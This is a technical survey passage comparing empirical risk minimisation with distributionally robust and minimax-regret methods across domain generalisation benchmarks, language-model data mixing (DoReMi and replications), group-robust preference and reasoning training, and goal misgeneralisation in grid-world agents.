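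This ERM was stronger than earlier versions. It beat the best published result by 0.8 to 2.0 points on each of the four datasets for which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list one. They credit a larger network, more varied distortions of the training images and careful tuning, and note that the same techniques might also improve competing methods. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) reports that DomainBed's published code and random seeds generate different settings and so do not reproduce the published scores. Small differences in the tables therefore deserve little weight.

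The WILDS benchmark of Koh and colleagues led to a similar conclusion. Zhai and colleagues summarise both benchmarks as showing that none of the specialised methods improved on ERM in most cases. But WILDS also includes group shift, where a specialised method can outperform ERM. On its CivilComments dataset, Kirichenko and colleagues list a worst-group score of 69.9% for group DRO, 14.3 points above ERM.

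Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, focused on shifts between subpopulations. They trained more than 10,000 models to test 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data. The algorithms improved worst-group accuracy for some types of shift but not for others. Raising worst-group accuracy could also make other important measures worse, so the best method depends on which measures matter most to the user.

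Tabular data, such as medical or financial records, has received less attention than images. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) covers 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks in fields such as finance, education and healthcare. It concludes that improving accuracy on the training distribution is likely to improve it under shift. This favours improving the basic model over adding a robust objective.

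In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 86,000 model configurations on five tabular datasets. The most common natural shift was a change in how labels relate to inputs. Theorems about covariate shift, including those that favour ERM, do not cover such changes. In a 2025 revision, Liu and colleagues also found that training settings affected DRO more than did the type or radius of the set of distributions it guarded against.

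### How validation data can decide the ranking

Training produces many candidate models, and one must be chosen. DomainBed shows how much this choice matters, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz applied three selection rules to the same training runs or settings. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the first four columns are averages over all seven datasets. MMD, like CORAL, penalises differences in feature distributions between domains.

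| Validation data | ERM | Group DRO | IRM | Best method | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training domains | 67.0 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 63.8 | 61.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 (MMD) | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Data from the test domain | 68.9 | 68.4 | 69.2 | 69.4 (MMD) | 58.5 | 70.2 |

Invariant risk minimisation beats ERM by 11.7 points on Colored MNIST when settings are chosen using validation data from the test domain, but does 0.2 points worse than ERM when the validation data come from the training domains. Colour predicts the label better than shape does in the training domains, so validation on those domains selects models that rely on colour and rules out the settings in which the penalty works.

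*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that regularised linear regression has a trade-off between the model's dependence on a misleading feature and its test loss on the training distribution. Some dependence can lower that loss, so a penalty chosen to minimise the loss need not remove the dependence.

Validation data from the test domain would solve this, but they are unavailable when the domain is really new. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz treat scores obtained with such data only as an indication of possible improvement, and limit each method to 20 evaluations on the test domain. They recommend that anyone who proposes a method also specify how to choose its settings. Leaving out each training domain in turn, which may seem the natural substitute, gave lower average accuracy for all nine methods.

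For group shift, it matters whether the validation data have group labels. Idrissi and colleagues repeated their model selection using average validation accuracy, which doesn't require group labels. Worst-group accuracy then fell from 80.5% to 65.6% for group DRO and from 78.8% to 68.4% for training on groups of equal size, reversing the ranking of the two methods. ERM fell to 57.9%.

Worst-class accuracy may be a usable substitute for group labels. Yang and colleagues found it surprisingly effective for choosing models, and LaBonte and colleagues found that using it led to the same choice of balancing method as worst-group accuracy on all three datasets they tried. Worst-class accuracy can work only if errors in a rare group noticeably lower the accuracy of the whole class.

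Differences in tuning also explain why reported gaps between ERM and group DRO vary so widely. The next table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Experiment | Tuning of ERM | ERM | Group DRO | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 experiments, tuned comparison | Penalty and epoch, by worst group | 63.7 | 91.4 | 27.7 |
| Pham and colleagues | Trained to convergence | 39.5 | 84.6 (from 2019) | 45.1 |
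| Idrissi and colleagues | 50 settings and epoch, by worst group | 85.5 | 87.1 | 1.6 |
| Izmailov and colleagues | Not tuned for the worst group | 68.8 | 90.6 | 21.8 |

Quoted scores are therefore a poor basis for ranking methods. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) call ERM suboptimal under distribution shift, but their survey compares the highest scores in the original papers without rerunning the methods. Such a comparison can't separate the effect of a method from that of its tuning.

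### Weight averaging as regularisation

Weight averaging can also strengthen ERM. It replaces the final parameters with their average over many training steps. Cha and colleagues (2021) used it in *SWAD* to improve on ordinary ERM in domain generalisation. They start averaging only after the early part of training, and attribute the gain to flatter minima, where small changes in the parameters hardly raise the loss.

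Averaging over training steps can limit fitting much as a penalty does. In the earlier example of two inputs at right angles, with weights 0.9 and 0.1 and step size 0.1, the model fitted both labels almost completely after 1,000 steps. The average over those steps fits 99% of the first label and 90% of the second. A penalty of μ = 0.01 gives nearly the same result, 99% and 91%. Averaging over T steps of size η acts roughly like a penalty of 1/(ηT) when T is large. SWAD leaves out the early steps that cause most of this effect, so its benefit probably comes more from smoothing out random fluctuations late in training.

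In *ERM++*, Teterwak and colleagues (2023) built a stronger baseline by also tuning the length of training, the use of the training data, the pretrained starting point and additional regularisers, while keeping the average training loss as the objective. A well-tuned ERM may therefore include a good deal of regularisation, so a tie between ERM and another method in DomainBed is not evidence that regularisation is unnecessary.

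### What a tie on average can show

DomainBed's headline figures average over test domains and then over datasets, so they can't establish that ERM does as well as other methods in the worst domain. An average can hide poor performance in a single domain, as with the steady and uneven classifiers in the theory of several sources.

Worst-domain scores would not settle the minimax question either, because a benchmark contains only a few of the possible domains. Even if another method beat ERM on all seven datasets, ERM could still be minimax-optimal, because that method might do worse than ERM on other domains. The tie does show that, on these datasets and with 20 settings each, none of the eight alternatives reliably found a stable relation that ERM had missed.

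Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection, that many benchmarks can't show whether a model relies on spurious features, such as the background, which predict the label only in some domains. If models with higher accuracy in the training domains always have higher accuracy in the test domain too, relying on such a feature doesn't visibly reduce test accuracy. A method that removes this reliance would then be expected to tie with ERM.

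In Izmailov and colleagues' experiments, the relationship between average and worst-group accuracy depended on the dataset. On the satellite images, the two rose together in a straight line across 40 models. On Waterbirds, many models had a worst-group accuracy of about 20% whatever their average accuracy. Waterbirds can therefore expose a shortcut that the satellite images might not.

In the same experiments, a model's average accuracy before retraining the last layer was a good predictor of its worst-group accuracy afterwards, even on Waterbirds and CelebA. Ordinary accuracy was therefore a good guide to the quality of a model's features, but a poor guide to whether the original classifier used them safely. If the shifts users meet resemble those in the satellite images, improving ordinary accuracy is sound advice, even if the benchmark cannot detect shortcuts.

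## Training studies of language models and agents

Researchers have also used worst-case objectives to train language models and agents. Some domains in this work are much more predictable than others. Much computer code is almost fully predictable, but even a perfect model could not predict most of the next words in a novel. The domain with the highest loss may therefore be the one where the model has least left to learn, so many of these methods measure a domain's loss against a reference, such as the best loss any model could reach there.

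### Subtracting the best achievable loss

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) defines a model's regret on a test distribution as its risk there minus the lowest risk that any candidate model attains there. The paper's method chooses the model whose largest regret across test distributions is smallest. This regret describes one fixed model, unlike the regret of the repeated game. Freni and colleagues later applied the same subtraction to random forests.

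Suppose a learner must divide a fixed amount of training data between code and fiction. The best achievable loss is 0.1 on code and 1.0 on fiction. Data from one domain do not help with the other, and the loss in each domain exceeds its best value by 0.1 divided by that domain's share of the data.

| Objective | Share of code | Share of fiction | Loss on code | Loss on fiction | Regret on code | Regret on fiction |
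|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest worst-case loss (DRO) | 10% | 90% | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.01 | 0.11 |
| Lowest worst-case regret | 50% | 50% | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Distributionally robust optimisation allocates nine tenths of the data to fiction and the rest to code, because the loss on fiction is high whatever the learner does. Compared with an even split, this lowers the loss on fiction by 0.09 and raises the loss on code by 0.81. Minimax regret splits the data evenly because the loss is equally easy to reduce in both domains.

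Agarwal and Zhang give an example in which noise in one domain leads DRO to choose a model with a worst-case regret of 0.21 over one with a worst-case regret of 0.03.

The subtraction can also mislead, as another of their examples shows:

| Model | Risk in domain 1 | Risk in domain 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0 | 1 |
| Second model | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Third model | slightly above 0.5 | 0.4 |

Minimax regret selects the second model because the third has slightly higher regret in domain 1. Regret there is measured against the specialist, which has a much lower risk in domain 1 than the other two models but is useless in domain 2. In domain 2, the second model has a risk of 0.9 and the third a risk of 0.4. DRO selects the third model, which Agarwal and Zhang consider arguably the right choice.

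Agarwal and Zhang also bound the effect of finite data. If no kind of case is more than B times as common in a test distribution as in training, a model learned from n examples has a worst-case regret that exceeds the lowest attainable by at most order B/√n. For squared loss and a convex class of models, the bound improves to order B/n. The lowest attainable worst-case regret may still be large when no single model suits every domain.

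To compute the regret exactly, a learner must first find the best model for each distribution. For a large language model, that would take a separate full-scale training run for every domain, so practical methods use references that take less compute to obtain.

### DoReMi

Language models learn from a mixture of sources such as web pages, books and code. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, use group DRO to choose the proportions of the mixture, in four steps:

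1. Train a small reference model, with 280 million parameters, on the default proportions.
2. Train a proxy model of the same size by group DRO on the excess loss, which is the proxy's loss minus the reference model's loss on the same text. Domains with a high excess loss gain weight.
3. Average the domain weights over the whole of the proxy's training, and discard the proxy.
4. Train the large model in the ordinary way on data drawn in these proportions.

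The final step is plain ERM, and DRO only sets the mixture proportions. This fits Słowik and Bottou's result that DRO often amounts to ERM on a well-chosen mixture.

Xie and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on The Pile, a collection of text from 22 domains. Its average accuracy on five tasks, mostly question answering, was 6.5 percentage points higher than that of a model trained on the default domain proportions. It reached the other model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Training the two small models took 8% as much computation as training the large one.

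Under the new proportions, the largest web source rose from 11% to 61% of the data, while scientific papers from arXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. The loss still fell in all 22 domains, so the default mixture was wasteful, and the improvement did not come from trading some domains off against others. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable domains need few examples, and that the extra web text also helps with other domains.

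They also tested whether subtracting the reference model's loss mattered. Weighting domains by the proxy model's loss alone did not reproduce the accuracy gains, and neither did favouring the domains where the reference model's loss was lowest.

The proxy model is trained by group DRO, so it can be compared with models of the same size trained by ERM. The table gives each model's log-perplexity on The Pile. Log-perplexity is the average loss per token (a word or part of a word).

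| Model | Worst domain | Average over domains | Domains better than baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 million parameters, ERM on default proportions | 2.39 | 2.32 | |
| 280 million, group DRO (the proxy) | 2.33 | 2.27 | 19 of 22 |
| 280 million, ERM on the proxy's proportions | 2.19 | 2.13 | 22 of 22 |
| 1 billion, ERM on default proportions | 1.94 | 1.87 | |
| 1 billion, group DRO (the proxy) | 2.11 | 2.02 | 0 of 22 |
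| 1 billion, ERM on the proxy's proportions | 1.92 | 1.83 | 19 of 22 |

At both sizes, ERM on the new proportions beat group DRO even in the worst domain. All these losses are far above zero, so an exact fit can't be the reason. Xie and colleagues suspect the cause is that the proxy applies its weights by multiplying losses instead of drawing some domains more often. Haghtalab and colleagues' resampling method had a similar advantage over group DRO on images.

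### Replications of DoReMi

Later comparisons were much less favourable to DoReMi. In *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility*, Held, Paranjape and colleagues (2025) re-implemented it on Dolma, a collection of 2.1 trillion tokens, and ranked 15 ways of mixing the data on benchmarks of coding, mathematics, translation, reasoning and general knowledge. They ran DoReMi from three starting mixtures. The comparison covered two settings, one with plentiful data and one in which some sources had to be repeated during training. The table gives mean ranks for the largest training runs (lower is better).

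| Starting mixture | Plentiful data: start | Plentiful data: DoReMi | Scarce data: start | DoReMi, scarce data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6.5 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 15.0 |
| In proportion to size | 10.4 | 13.7 | 5.6 | 10.2 |
| Hand-chosen (OLMo) | 9.5 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 9.1 |

DoReMi ranked below the mixture it started from in all six comparisons, though the ranks do not show how large the differences were. A simple rule called UniMax did better than all the earlier methods, with mean ranks of 3.8 and 3.7. It spreads training as evenly as possible over the sources, with a limit on how often each source can be repeated, and it does not require measuring loss.

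UniMax penalises the mixture by minimising the sum of the sources' squared shares. Held and colleagues combined this penalty with estimates of each source's usefulness from small training runs. Removing the penalty worsened the mean rank from 4.1 to 8.2 when data were plentiful and from 5.0 to 6.7 when they were scarce. Explicit regularisation clearly helped here, but it constrained the choice of data and not how the model fitted them.

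In *DataFlex*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a more positive result. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in separate runs on 6 billion and 30 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a seven-domain collection. DoReMi lowered overall log-perplexity from 4.217 to 4.134 in the smaller run and from 3.584 to 3.562 in the larger one. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose by about half a percentage point in each run, to 25.8% and 26.0%. Guessing among the test's four options would give 25%, so these scores are weak evidence of ability.

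DoReMi is meant to limit the worst excess loss on any domain. With 6 billion tokens, however, it raised log-perplexity by 0.78 on code from GitHub, 0.45 on Wikipedia and 0.39 on StackExchange, compared with training on the natural proportions. With 30 billion tokens, it lowered log-perplexity on six of the seven domains and left it almost unchanged on the other.

Liang and colleagues observe that DoReMi's objective favours domains with plenty of data, and the choice of reference model may explain this. Suppose the best achievable loss in a rare domain is 1.0, but the reference model has seen so little of it that its loss is 1.8. A proxy model with a loss of 1.8 then has zero excess loss, so the objective does not favour giving the domain more weight, although the proxy's true regret is 0.8. Subtracting the loss of a weak reference model can therefore hide the poor performance that a worst-case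 objective is meant to detect.

Other mixing methods share this difficulty with DoReMi. *Aioli* (2024) reports that existing methods did worse than plain stratified sampling on at least one of six datasets, by up to 6.9 points of perplexity. According to *Repetition Mismatch* (2026), newer methods fit formulas that predict the loss from the mixture proportions, or treat the choice of mixture as a regression problem. *Olmix* (2026) finds little consensus on how to design such methods, but its own mixtures improved downstream results by 11.6% over training without mixing. Proportions clearly matter, but there is only weak evidence that group DRO finds good ones.

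### Groups of people

After the first stage of training, developers usually adjust a language model to human preferences, using pairs of answers in which people preferred one. Fitting the average preference can neglect a minority. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) apply group DRO to this stage. They add the person's group to the prompt and minimise the highest preference loss over the groups.

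One study tested a robust method that weights groups during training on Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, the preferred answer was the one most people in that country had chosen, and the rejected answer was another option picked at random. Over five runs, the robust method had a lower loss and a higher accuracy on the worst group than the same training without group weights. It gave more weight to the second and fifth groups, which had been the hardest from the start. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan, with 570 and 712 questions. The smallest groups were India with 376 and China with 309. In that case, weighting groups by rarity would have favoured India and China over the hardest groups.

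Ramesh and colleagues use the raw loss, which could be a problem if the training data were individual opinions rather than majority answers. If a group splits evenly on every question, no model can get an average loss below log 2, or 0.69, on that group. If another group agrees 95% of the time, the lowest possible loss is 0.20. The adversary would then keep its weight on the divided group even after the model had reached the lowest possible loss there. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead uses regret, defined for each prompt as the shortfall from the best policy (a rule for choosing answers).

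### Groups of problems

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model attempts each problem several times, and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, group mathematics problems by how often the model has recently solved them, so a problem changes group as the model improves. They test two adversaries separately. The first gives more weight to groups with a high average loss. The second keeps the average at four attempts per problem but moves attempts towards groups where attempts are more informative. In theory, a group with four times the variance of another should get twice as many attempts.

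Three sizes of Qwen3 were trained on about 14,000 problems. The table gives the percentage of benchmark problems that each model solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Model size | Standard training | Weighted groups | Reallocated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

The gains of 5 to 7 points are consistent across sizes, although choosing each run's best checkpoint can overstate the performance of a method whose scores fluctuate. In a smaller study on the MATH benchmark, single-attempt accuracy on the worst group was 33.9% with standard training, 37.7% with an earlier form of group DRO and 39.6% with the new weighting.

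It is less clear whether these gains come from guarding against the worst case. The loss that sets the weights uses rewards standardised within each problem's attempts, which average zero for easy and hard problems alike. Until the model moves away from the version that made the attempts, the loss differs between problems only because of a penalty for drifting from the base model. Panaganti and colleagues report that late in training, most of the weight was on problems that the model already solved on 60% to 90% of recent visits. The method seems to work as a curriculum of problems within the model's reach, whereas a true worst-case adversary would have chosen the hardest ones.

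*Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) bases each task's weight partly on its improvement. It raised performance on the worst task while keeping average accuracy competitive. Its robustness extends only to tasks in the training mixture, and it relies on rewards that a program can verify.

### Agents that learn the wrong goal

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. For example, a mouse trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner may learn to run to that corner, which will fail once the cheese is usually elsewhere. Like a classifier that relies on the background in Waterbirds, the mouse has learned a rule that fails only in cases that are rare in training.

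*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares two objectives for such an agent. The usual one is the average return (total reward, scaled between 0 and 1) over the training mazes. The other is the worst-case regret, where the regret in a maze is the best possible return minus the agent's return.

Their first theorem shows that training for average return can produce an agent that fails after the shift. Suppose that training stops once the agent is within 0.01 of the best average return, and that 1% of the training mazes have cheese away from the corner. An agent that always runs to the corner loses at most 1 in each of those mazes and nothing in the others, so its average shortfall is at most 0.01. Training may therefore stop there, and the agent can then fail in almost every maze after the shift. The theorem does not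 establish how likely this outcome is.

Their second theorem shows that approximately minimising the worst-case regret is sufficient to prevent the failure. They assume that the agent can see which maze it is in, so one policy can be optimal in all of them and the lowest worst-case regret is zero. An agent within 0.01 of that minimum has a regret of at most 0.01 in every maze, and therefore in every mixture of mazes. If every shift is possible, the condition is also necessary. A shift can then put all the weight on a single maze, so an agent within 0.01 of the best under every shift must have a regret of at most 0.01 in each maze. The same argument reduced the adversary's mixtures to single domains in the one-shot game.

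Maximising the worst-case return would not give the same protection. If a wall completely encloses the cheese in one maze, every agent gets zero return there, so good and bad agents have the same worst-case return. The regret in that maze is also zero, so a regret-maximising adversary ignores it.

### Testing the regret objective

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three simulated grid worlds. In each, they varied the share of training levels that could reveal the wrong goal, from 0.001% to 10%, and then tested the agents only on such levels.

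| Environment | Common training levels | Revealing levels | Share needed with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | About 10% |

In the third environment, the mouse earns rewards by opening chests and needs a key for each. Collecting every key is sensible when keys are scarce, but wastes time when there are ten keys and three chests.

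The regret-based methods collect levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and train on them. One of these methods, ACCEL, also randomly changes the levels it has collected. In the first environment, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal when only 1% of the levels were revealing. When the researchers computed the best possible return in each level exactly, ACCEL was robust in all three environments, even when only 0.001% of the levels were revealing.

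That calculation is rarely possible outside a small simulated world. The practical version uses the highest return the agent has achieved in a level as an estimate of the best possible return. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. The agent rarely opens all three chests by chance, and if it has never opened more than one, the method treats one chest as the best possible result and estimates little or no regret. Similarly, DoReMi can fail to detect a neglected domain when its reference model is weak.

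The regret-based methods also failed when revealing levels were so rare that the adversary seldom or never encountered one. ACCEL succeeded even when the original training levels included none, but only if its random changes could create them. The method also needs correct rewards in the rare levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that designers may specify rewards badly in exactly those cases.

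### Assumptions that no longer hold

The convergence guarantees for group DRO require convex losses, so Ramesh and colleagues' version covers a language model only if training updates just its last layer. Panaganti and colleagues prove their guarantee for the convex case and treat it only as a guiding principle for deep networks. Their groups also change during training, unlike the fixed domains in the repeated game.

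DoReMi's last two steps would be justified in a convex game with a single best model, because ERM on the adversary's long-run average weights would recover the minimax solution. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks. The proxy with 280 million parameters gave the most weight to one web source and the proxy with 1 billion gave the most to another, which Xie and colleagues take to suggest that the weights may have several local optima. The best proportions could also depend on model size, even if the losses were convex.

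The theorems about goal misgeneralisation assume that training finds a policy close to the minimax one, rather than assuming convexity. Follow-the-perturbed-leader similarly assumes a routine that finds global minima. Training in the keys-and-chests environment did not find a near-minimax policy when the estimate of the best return was weak.
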